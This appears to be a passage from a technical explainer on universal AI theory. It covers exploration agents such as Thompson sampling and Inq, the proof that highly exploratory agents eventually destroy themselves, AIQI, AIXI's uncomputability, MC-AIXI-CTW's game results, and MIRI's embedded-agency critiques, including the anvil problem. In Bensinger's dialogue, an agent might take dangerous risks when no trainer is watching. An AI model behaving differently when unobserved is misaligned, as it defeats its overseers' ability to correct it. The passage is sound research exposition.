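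Asymptotic optimality avoids the difficulty because it measures the gap between the agent and the best policy from the agent's current history. In a trap where every action gives reward 0, the best policy also gets 0, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could become weakly optimal by entering traps, and they doubt that the criterion is a good one.

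### Agents that explore more

Several agents add exploration and so achieve the long-run guarantees that AIXI lacks. The simplest to describe uses Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for slot machine problems. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues adapt it to any countable class of environments as follows.

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
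2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights with everything observed, and draw again.

In the worlds with two buttons, AIXI ignores a hidden reward once the worlds containing it have too little weight to justify a test. The Thompson sampler draws each world in proportion to its weight. If the real world is n, its weight does not fall to zero, so after cycle n the sampler will eventually draw it, press I and find the reward.

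Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. Equivalently, the probability of a gap larger than any fixed size goes to zero. They give no rate of convergence and think that none is likely to exist for such large classes. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than time if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discount meets minor conditions.

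According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments. It acts as if the most favourable environment consistent with its history were real, and in a finite class its history can contradict that assumption only finitely many times.

Other agents decide when to explore by estimating how much they will learn. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced, starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects the burst to change its weights by more than a threshold that shrinks over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible applies only to deterministic policies, though Leike and Hutter's paper relied on it and still listed strong optimality as impossible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter,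 2019) presents Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which explores at random with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. The paper proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded.

An agent can resolve the dilemma of the two buttons by pressing I at random, with a probability that approaches zero. Its value in the dull world then approaches 0.5, and if the probability falls slowly enough, the agent is certain to press I again after any cycle n. A fixed schedule of this kind is not enough in general. An agent that explores in cycle t with probability 1/t may never notice an effect that is visible only at exponentially growing intervals.

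### The price of trying everything

Agents that explore this thoroughly will also try dangerous actions. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's destruction, either happens or stops being accessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for k cycles would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε.

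The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything infinitely often. However often an experiment has failed, some computable environment is consistent with the whole history and would reward the next attempt. An agent with a guarantee for all computable environments has to allow for this. The risk accumulates with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is about 37 per cent over 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000.

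The agent avoids destruction only if it eventually becomes unable to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer harm itself would have lost most of its normal abilities. Their theorem assumes that the agent cannot permanently approach the maximum reward, because an agent that could would have no reason to keep exploring. They report that the result holds without this assumption for all asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

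The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI can forever refuse an experiment that seems dangerous. This protects it from traps, but it also misses the reward when the experiment is safe. No agent can tell whether there is a trap without trying the experiment or learning from someone who has.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that uses such a person as a mentor. Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with traps, averaged over 20 runs. Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps.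 However, Mentee is guaranteed only to do at least as well as its mentor, and results on a small grid are weak evidence about harder environments.

### AIQI: predicting returns directly

All these agents weigh models of the environment. In February 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, presented the first agent to have a comparable guarantee without using such models. The agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), instead predicts its own return, which is the normalised discounted sum of its future rewards.

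AIQI limits the number of possible returns by counting only the first H rewards and rounding the result down to a multiple of 1/M. It holds a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, each of which assigns a probability to every possible return, given a history and a possible next action. In each cycle, AIQI calculates the expected return of every action and usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead. It never simulates the environment or searches a tree of possible futures.

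Delayed returns complicate learning, because AIQI cannot compute the return of cycle t until it has received H rewards, and by then it has made further predictions. It therefore rotates through N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. Each mixture predicts once every N cycles, so the return from its previous turn is always available.

AIQI starts by predicting the returns of its own current behaviour. It improves that behaviour by choosing the action with the highest predicted return, and its later predictions reflect the improvement. Kim and Lee prove that, for any chosen ε and with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. With the same settings, AIQI's value in the mixture environment also comes within ε of the best, so it is almost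 Bayes-optimal in the long run.

The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must contain the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. This is harder to satisfy than for AIXI because those probabilities depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixtures. Kim and Lee meet the condition with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same devices. Their method also gives a guarantee for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions, if it sometimes explores at random. The original proof for Self-AIXI relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified.

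AIQI lacks AIXI's guarantee of being self-optimising in any class of environments that has a self-optimising policy. If the histories come from another policy, AIQI learns to predict that policy's returns and may choose poor actions. Kim and Lee construct a class that has a self-optimising policy but in which AIQI is not even approximately self-optimising. The Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising in that class by Hutter's theorem.

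AIQI's random actions also expose it to traps. With |A| actions to choose from, it takes any particular sequence of k actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^k at each opportunity. If the opportunity to destroy itself keeps recurring, AIQI will eventually take it by chance.

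## Computing and approximating AIXI

No program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines its prior. The proof in *On the Computability of AIXI* starts by assuming that such a program exists. A second program could then use it to implement an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 in every cycle after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so the universal mixture gives it a positive weight w.

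In this environment AIXI receives only zeros and learns to expect them, so the value it assigns to its own policy eventually falls below w. Doing something else has a value of at least w, because it earns full reward in an environment that fits the whole history and so has kept its weight. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would switch, which means the first program did not compute AIXI.

### How far AIXI is from computable

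The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes-or-no questions by how many alternating phrases "there is" and "for all" precede a condition that a program can check. A Σ_n question has n phrases and begins with "there is", a Π_n question has the same number but begins with "for all", and a Δ_n question can be written in either form. Computable functions are at level Δ_1, lower semicomputable functions at Σ_1, and limit computable functions at Δ_2, the highest level that an ordinary program can approximate.

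Solomonoff's prior M is in Σ_1, meaning that it can be approximated from below, because a program can add up the weights of more and more programs that print x. Predictions are harder to approximate because the probability that a follows x is a ratio, M(xa) / M(x). The estimates of M(xa) and M(x) never decrease as the calculation continues, but their ratio can rise or fall. If the estimates run 0.2/0.4, 0.2/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, for example, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.6. Leike and Hutter show that these conditional probabilities are limit computable but cannot be approximated from below alone or from above alone.

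For a fixed lifetime, the value of an action is also limit computable. As with AIμ, the need to resolve exact ties makes choosing the best action one level harder. An ε-optimal agent, which settles for a value within ε of the best, avoids the extra level. Leike and Hutter prove these upper bounds:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ in a known computable environment that never stalls | Δ_2 | Δ_1 |
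| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ_3 | Δ_2 |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive value | Δ_3 | Δ_2 |
| AIXI with discounting, iterative value | Δ_4 | Δ_3 |

The last two rows differ because some environments in AIXI's class stall, meaning they stop producing percepts. The recursive value counts each reward as it arrives, while the iterative value, which Hutter used in his 2005 book, counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stalls, while another gives 0.01 and then 0 forever. An agent that uses the iterative value chooses the second action. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the recursive sum, so a program can approach that sum from below, whereas the iterative sum may shrink again as histories end.

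Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but the lower bounds they prove are narrower. For some universal machines, even an ε-optimal agent with the iterative value is not limit computable. For the other two versions of AIXI, they prove only that the agent is uncomputable and, for some machines, at least as hard as any Σ_1 question. This leaves a gap between these lower bounds and Δ_3.

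Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research. The ε-optimal agent with the recursive value is limit computable. They add that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

### A mixture without missing probability

Stalled programs would not be a problem if the mixture contained only proper probability measures, but no program can list exactly the machines that compute such measures. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of all computable measures was not even limit computable. In August 2026, Wyeth posted *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which constructs a limit-computable mixture of this kind, worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. At stage t, the algorithm treats each Turing machine as follows.

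1. Run the machine for a limited number of steps to get estimates of the probabilities of various strings. Each estimate confines one probability to a short interval.
2. Stop collecting intervals if an estimate fails to arrive in time or contradicts the earlier ones.
3. Use a fixed rule to pick one measure that satisfies all the intervals collected so far.

The mixture is the weighted average of the measures picked for all the machines. If a machine computes a measure, its intervals converge to that measure as t grows. If it stalls or produces inconsistent output, it supplies only finitely many intervals, so the rule in step 3 eventually picks the same computable measure every time. The picked measure converges in both cases, so the weighted average converges too.

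Like M, this mixture predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor in the long run, and its predictions are limit computable. Unlike M, it loses no probability. Wyeth concludes that this weakens the case for M as the one canonical universal prior, although M still predicts better on some infinite sequences. The post has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth warns of a small chance of errors. It also covers only sequences without actions. An AIXI built on a version with actions would still be uncomputable, because the proof above applies to any mixture that contains every computable environment.

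### AIXItl

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) proposed a computable agent now known as AIXItl. It chooses among programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. A bad program could output a huge estimate, so AIXItl uses only programs that provably never overestimate.

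1. Before the first cycle, search all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal system. Keep every program for which there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true value under the universal mixture.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits. Cut the others off after t steps per cycle, and count the estimate as 0 if a program has not finished.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the current history.
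4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.

Each cycle runs up to about 2^l programs for t steps each, so it takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, not counting the initial proof search. With l = 100 (about twelve characters of text) and t = 1,000,000, a cycle takes about 10^36 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action.

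Hutter describes AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits t and l, but AIXItl itself exceeds the limit t. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains that the ideal agent would need only t steps and be at least as intelligent as every other agent within these limits, but that such an agent may not exist. Hutter therefore accepts a running time that is longer by a constant factor of 2^l.

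"Superior" also refers to proven estimates, not to reward. Suppose one program has a true value of 0.9 but a provable estimate of 0.3, while another has a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.4. AIXItl follows the second program. It ignores even an excellent program if no proof of the permitted length verifies its estimates.

### Environments whose programs always halt

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes environments in a language whose programs all halt, such as a typed lambda calculus. This is a formal language of functions whose rules for combining them rule out endless loops. The language can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit. Katayama's agent, UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI), also allows programs of any length.

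UCAI therefore has to add up infinitely many terms. Very long programs have little total weight, so a finite part of the sum gives the result to any desired precision. Writing the result in binary is still a problem. When an algorithm adds 0.010101... and 0.001010..., the sum looks like 0.0111..., but a later carry could turn it into 0.1000..., so the algorithm may never be able to output the first digit. Katayama allows −1 as a digit alongside 0 and 1, so the algorithm can output a 1 early and use a later −1 to lower the value if needed.

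Exact ties remain a problem. Katayama chooses the low-order digits of the prior weights at random and proves that the agent can then compute its action exactly with probability 1.

The claim in the title depends on how one interprets AIXItl. Katayama describes it as limiting the length and running time of the programs that model the environment. In Hutter's construction, the limits apply to the programs that propose actions, and proofs are used to evaluate those programs against the full universal mixture. Katayama's argument shows that UCAI considers more environments than a mixture with fixed limits would, but not that it would collect more reward than AIXItl. UCAI is also less general than AIXI, because a language in which every program halts cannot express every computable environment.

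### Learning with context trees

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, revised December 2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues present what they call the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the universal mixture with context-tree weighting, a method of predicting binary sequences published in 1995, and exact planning with random sampling.

Context-tree weighting uses hypotheses called prediction suffix trees. Such a tree looks at the latest bit of the history, then perhaps at the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds a probability for the next bit. In an example that Veness and colleagues give in their shorter 2010 paper, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3 if the history ends in 10. The agent learns these probabilities from experience. If a zeros and b ones have followed a certain context, the leaf gives the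 next bit a probability of

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

of being 1. After three ones and no zeros, this is 0.875.

The agent does not know which tree is right, so it mixes all trees up to some depth D, with more weight on smaller ones. There are 5 trees of depth at most 2, 26 of depth at most 3 and 677 of depth at most 4, and the experiments used depths up to 96. Listing the trees is therefore impossible, but a recursion gives the exact mixture. Let L(n) be the probability that a single leaf at node n would have given to the bits seen in that context. The mixture's probability P(n) for those bits is

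P(n) = ½ · L(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the two longer contexts that extend n. Half the weight goes to trees that stop at n and half to trees that look one bit further back. At depth D, P(n) is simply L(n). A new bit affects only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the time per bit is proportional to D and does not grow with the agent's age.

The value of P at the root is Σ 2^(−Γ(M)) · M(e_1:t || a_1:t), summed over trees M, where Γ(M) is the length of a code for M. AIXI's mixture has the same form, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of Γ and all semicomputable environments in place of the trees. The agent treats its actions as inputs, adding their bits to the context without learning to predict them.

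### Planning by sampling

To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW simulates many possible futures and keeps the average results in a search tree. Each simulation runs as follows.

1. At a history h already in the tree, try any action not yet tried there. Otherwise take the action a with the highest score

 V(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha)),

 where V(ha) is the average reward after a so far, T counts visits, m is the number of cycles left to plan, α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards, and C is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.
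2. Draw a percept from the context-tree mixture and update the mixture as if the percept were real.
3. On reaching a history not yet explored, choose actions at random up to the horizon.
4. Add the total reward to the averages along the path, then undo the updates to the mixture.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the expectimax values for the mixture. Step 2 lets the simulated agent learn as it goes, so the search can account for the value of gathering information, as AIXI does.

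### Scores on small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems with known solutions, without telling it the rules. In *tiger*, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other gold (a reward of 10). It can first listen, for a penalty of 1, to get a clue that is right 85 per cent of the time. In *extended tiger*, the gold is worth 30, but the agent can hear the clue only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent played an opponent that used an equilibrium strategy.

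The table shows how much experience and search brought the agent close to optimal play, and its average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The last column shows the score of a simpler planner that used the same learned model and number of simulations, but built no search tree and chose every action after the first at random.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time | Reward | Simpler planner |
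|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
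| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. Any move earns 0 on average against random play, but scissors loses to rock a third of the time, and paper is then certain to win the next round. An agent that plays scissors until it loses, then plays paper once and repeats, gets one of these certain wins every four rounds on average. Its average score is therefore 0.25 per round, which is what MC-AIXI-CTW scored. In poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056, and MC-AIXI-CTW's score matches this to two decimal places.

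Tree search made a large difference only in extended tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open the right door in that order. Veness and colleagues suspect that in most of these modest problems an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. Their agent matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could run the comparison. They wrote their own version of U-Tree because no reference version was public.

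A ninth test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about 10^60 underlying states. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and whether food is near. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the best possible score for this game.

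### From the approximation back to the ideal

These results show that AIXI's formula can still produce a working agent when both of its uncomputable parts are replaced. They are much weaker evidence about AIXI itself, partly because the agent's hypotheses are so limited. In tiger, each cycle takes 11 bits, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than nine cycles. A short program can describe a world where the first action determines the reward in cycle 100, but these trees cannot learn the connection if nothing in the recent history records that action. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

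The experiments also did not test whether planning alone produces enough exploration. The agent looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, too few for the benefits of most exploration to appear, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random some of the time while it learned. Under their settings, it still chose about 61 per cent of its actions at random after 500,000 cycles of noughts and crosses. The games also let the agent recover from every mistake, so the scores do not show how AIXI would handle traps. The agent's theoretical guarantee, which Veness and colleagues admit is not fully rigorous, covers only environments that allow such recovery.

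Later work has mostly made the approximation more efficient. The shorter 2010 paper used one context tree for all the bits of a percept, while the revised agent has a separate tree for each bit. The experience needed for near-optimal play fell from 50,000 cycles to 2,500 in the cheese maze and from a million to 10,000 in rock-paper-scissors, but stayed at five million in poker. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues trained a context tree to predict the agent's own choices and used its predictions in place of random actions in step 3, which improved the results.

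In March 2026, Noah announced an update to Infotheory, a free software library, in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*. According to the developer's own benchmarks, Infotheory's version of MC-AIXI-CTW is faster and uses less memory than the original program in every configuration tested. The update also adds AIQI and a larger class of models.

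## The assumption that the agent stands outside its environment

The agent that learned Pac-Man ran on an ordinary computer, and nothing in the maze could interfere with that computer. A robot running the same program would carry its processor with it, and heat, a power cut or a falling weight could stop the processor. Critics of AIXI argue that its definition does not allow the environment to stop the agent's computation in this way.

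### A player outside the game and an agent inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) criticises this assumption using two characters. Demski and Garrabrant were both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The first character, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

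Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. The world is bigger than she is, so no complete model of it fits in her head. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage or alter her.

Demski and Garrabrant call Alexei and AIXI dualistic agents and call Emmy an embedded agent. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of its environment. These features overlap. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, in which case her decision would affect the world in several places at once instead of through one channel.

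Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting research into four areas:

- Decision theory asks what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself part of the world.
- Work on embedded world-models asks how an agent can learn when the true world is too large to be among its hypotheses.
- Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or turn into one, without losing its original goals.
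- Subsystem alignment concerns how an agent can prevent the processes it runs from working against it.

### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

Every hypothesis ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) in AIXI's class assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, and none describes how the agent chooses its actions. The rule for choosing them appears only in the planning recursion, which adds to each reward the value V*(h a e) of the best plan after the percept e. By using this term, AIXI assumes that after every possible percept, even the sight of an anvil about to land on its processor, it will still be running with its whole history intact and will again choose the best action. Experience cannot correct this assumption because it is part of the formula, not a hypothesis whose weight could change.

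Even if AIXI were computable, so that its hypothesis class could contain a copy of it, the hypotheses would still treat AIXI's actions as inputs from outside the environment.

AIXI can nevertheless represent some effects of changes to its own hardware. Rob Bensinger, a critic of AIXI then at MIRI, published comments from three anonymous specialists in the theory. One of them imagines a change to the agent's hardware after cycle 718, so that choosing action a_1 has the effect that a_2 used to have. An environment that behaves this way is computable, so AIXI already considers it. AIXI also considers environments in which, after some accident, ν(e | h a) is the same for every action a. It can therefore represent losing all influence over the world, but not the end of the calculation that selects its actions.

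Memory loss is a harder case. Suppose a fault erases all but the last 100 cycles from the machine's memory, and the machine then takes the actions AIXI would choose for that shortened history. No program can compute those choices, so the exact hypothesis may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, although the class contains computable approximations of it. The specialist accepts that AIXI cannot fully understand an uncomputable change like this, but adds that no computable agent could either.

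### A problem that the boundary prevents

Treating actions as inputs also has an advantage, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of the world, which pays out whatever it takes. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more than taking the $10, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

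Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

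AIXI cannot make this mistake because its hypotheses predict what would follow from taking the $10 whether or not it does so, and its calculation does not use proofs about its own choice. A theory that places the agent inside its own model needs another way to define what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### The anvil problem

Yudkowsky argued that a physical machine built to approximate AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. Bensinger develops this argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob B, who speaks for Bensinger, and a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia.

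Xia suggests giving the machine a scanner that passes over its transistors and reports their states as percepts. It could then learn how its body and its computations are related. Rob B replies that the machine would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that its future actions come from an intact memory. Its expectations about what happens after the anvil lands would depend on its experience. For example, if it had noticed that dirt on the camera lens blocks its view, it might expect to see better once the camera was gone.

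Xia next proposes training the agent with small punishments whenever it approaches a danger. Rob B has three objections. The agent would learn which things its trainers consider dangerous, and they may overlook some. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, and try the cliff when nobody is there. And a brief punishment may not outweigh the hope of something wonderful at the bottom of the cliff.

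Some numbers show how much that last objection matters. Suppose an agent with the discount factor γ = 0.99 earns 0.5 per cycle. It expects a jump to cost it one cycle's reward, followed by a reward of 1 forever with probability p and 0.5 forever otherwise. Jumping is then better if

0.99 · (0.5 + 0.5p) > 0.5,

which holds for any p above about 1 per cent. If the agent instead expected a reward of 0 forever whenever the wonderful outcome failed to appear, it would jump only if 0.99p > 0.5, or p above about 51 per cent. The agent needs to expect a permanent loss, and lessons that it survives contain only temporary ones.

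The specialists were not persuaded that these problems are unique to AIXI. One argued that receiving no more percepts is effectively the same as receiving a blank observation with the lowest reward forever, and AIXI can represent the latter. An agent that has not yet learned that anvils are harmful may well drop one on itself, as a child might. According to Wyeth, Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil, since people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly managed fine.

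A reader objected that people also feel pain, and that those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. This suggests that pain, rather than an understanding of their own bodies, protects most people. Wyeth answered that engineers can give a robot pain sensors that lower its reward, without first explaining to it what its body is. This would help with injuries that cause pain before they become fatal, but the robot would still have to work out for itself that a painless and unfamiliar hazard could kill it.

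### What a history can teach about its own end

Consider two environments that behave identically until something crushes the agent's processor. After that, ν_end gives a reward of 0 forever, while ν_on gives a reward of 1 forever. Every history in which the processor is still intact has the same probability in both, so Bayes' rule gives

w(ν_end | h) / w(ν_on | h) = w(ν_end) / w(ν_on).

A machine that stops computing when its processor breaks can never use a history that includes the break. While it runs, the ratio of the two environments' weights stays at its prior value. Seeing an identical machine crushed doesn't change the ratio, because both environments can predict that observation equally well.

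Experience can still affect the agent's expectations indirectly, by favouring general laws. Xia imagines engineers holding a magnet to a fuse and showing the agent that its right arm slows down. After many such tests, the shortest program that fits might predict that the agent loses control in proportion to the damage. Another program could make the same predictions, except that total destruction leads to paradise. If this exception takes 10 more bits, the second program has 1/1024 of the weight of the first, and the agent leaves the anvil alone. The tests rule out programs that are wrong about small injuries, but both of these programs fit the tests, so only the preference for short programs separates them.

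A reader of Rob B's dialogue suggested a case with more direct evidence. Suppose one agent runs on machines in several cities, which share all their data. Each time a machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. The agent could again generalise, this time from repeated losses of part of its own input, and infer that losing the last machine would leave it unable to see or act anywhere.

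Rob B counts the bits differently. He treats stopping as the exception because the agent's percepts have never stopped before. A program that reproduces the history and then halts needs an instruction to halt, and some program without that instruction will be shorter. He compares predicting a halt to burning yourself on the toaster several times in one morning and concluding that the universe will end if you try again.

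His comparison is fair for a program that only extends a pattern of percepts. If the shortest program simulates a physical world and reads the percepts off a particular chip, destroying the chip is an ordinary event in the simulation. The program still needs a rule for what to output once the chip is gone, and the agent cannot learn which rule is right from any history available to it. The anvil problem therefore depends partly on the relative lengths of such programs, which nobody has calculated.

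AIXI's class of environments includes some that stop producing percepts, and some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's death. One specialist estimated that AIXI initially assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(t)) to dying in cycle t, which is higher for round numbers than for most others of similar size. He thought suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, and called for a formal proof or disproof.

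### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

Wyeth traced his disagreement with Hutter to a gap in the definition of AIXI. The definition specifies what AIXI does after histories it could have produced itself, but not what it should do if the history contains an action it would never have chosen, such as one caused by an electrode in its processor.

The usual extension lets AIXI choose the best next action whatever has happened so far. Wyeth compares AIXI to a player who takes over the controller from a clumsy friend. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's poor moves, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own hardware from an action forced by the electrode.

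His alternative ignores the recorded actions. From the percepts alone, the agent recalculates the actions that its policy π would have chosen:

a*_1 = π(h_1), then a*_t = π(a*_1 e_1 ... a*_(t−1) e_(t−1)).

The agent then plans as if it had chosen these actions. If its percepts also show what its body did, its model of the environment has to account for any mismatch.

In the environment that repeats the agent's bit as its reward, suppose a lamp lights one cycle before an electrode reverses the agent's next bit. The agent chooses 1, the electrode sends 0, and the reward is 0. Under the usual extension, the history records that sending 0 earned 0, as it always does, so AIXI keeps choosing 1 after the lamp lights and earning 0. The recalculating agent compares the 1 it would have chosen with the reward of 0, learns that the lamp signals a reversal, and starts choosing 0 after the lamp lights,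 which earns it 1.

Wyeth proves a general version of this. Let f(a' | h a) be the probability that the body carries out a' when the agent chooses a after history h. The interference and the environment μ can be combined into one new environment:

μ_f(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ μ(e_1:t || a'_1:t) · f(a'_1 | h_1 a_1) · ... · f(a'_t | h_t a_t),

summed over all the actions a'_1:t that the body might carry out, with each h_i recording the actions it did carry out. The theorem states that the recalculating agent, with f interfering, earns exactly the same expected reward in μ as an undisturbed AIXI would earn in μ_f. If μ and f are computable, μ_f belongs to AIXI's class, so AIXI can learn about the interference as it would learn about anything else.

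Wyeth then argues informally that the agent would avoid the anvil. Engineers would first let it learn physics and tamper harmlessly with its processor. It should then conclude that crushing the processor would cause permanent interference and perhaps a reward of 0 forever. This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, because it extends lessons from survivable tampering to an event the agent cannot survive. It relies on the same preference for simple laws as the magnet example.

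Wyeth does not claim to have solved every problem of embeddedness. The theorem assumes that the agent always calculates a* correctly, whereas a real machine would only approximate it. With more computing power, such a machine might treat its earlier, poorer choices as interference and so learn to value better hardware, but Wyeth could not prove this. A reader pointed out that a machine can predict the effects of losing computing power more easily than the effects of gaining a lot of it, because it cannot work out in advance what a much more capable version of itself would do.

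### The argument that actions have no effect

Paul Christiano considers a different failure in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He imagines a physical approximation of AIXI in an indestructible box. As the machine learns physics, it may find that the physics of the computer in the box already explains its outputs. Christiano expects the machine to then doubt that its decisions have any effect and to begin behaving erratically, guided only by far-fetched hypotheses in which they do.

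AIXI can model its environment with two kinds of program. One simulates the whole world, including the computer, and ignores the actions it receives as input. The other simulates the same world but replaces the computer's output with those actions. The replacement takes extra code, say 30 bits, so the program that ignores the actions starts with about a billion times the weight of the other.

Wyeth replies that AIXI's programs receive the actions as input, so a program can get them right every time by copying them. A program that ignores this input has to derive the actions from physics. If the derivation depends on noise or on unknown details of the computer's memory, the program must include those details or guess. Each action that is in effect a coin toss reduces the program's advantage by one bit, so the advantage is gone after 30 such actions. The program could keep its advantage if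 the computer were fully predictable, so the reply is weaker for a simple deterministic approximation than for AIXI itself, which no program in the class can simulate exactly.

Wyeth also argues that hypotheses in which actions have no effect would cancel out. Suppose they have a total weight of w and predict a value of c whatever the agent does. The value of action a is then

w · c + (1 − w) · V(a),

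where V(a) is its average value under the remaining hypotheses. The first term is the same for every action, so even with w = 0.99 the agent prefers whichever action has the highest V(a). This shows that doubt alone does not make an agent erratic, but it leaves open what the remaining hypotheses are like. If sensible ones dominate, the agent behaves normally. Christiano's worry is that strange ones might dominate, and neither he nor Wyeth has proved which would.

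### Bargaining with someone who reads the code

Nate Soares, then also a researcher at MIRI, looked for a concrete task that an embedded AIXI would fail. His example takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry their programs in registers that other robots can inspect. A robot called Rob has cargo worth $1, and another called Omega has cargo worth $100. Omega will give up its cargo if Rob commits to giving up his own, which he can prove only by having a simple program in his first eight registers that will drop the cargo and do nothing else that turn.

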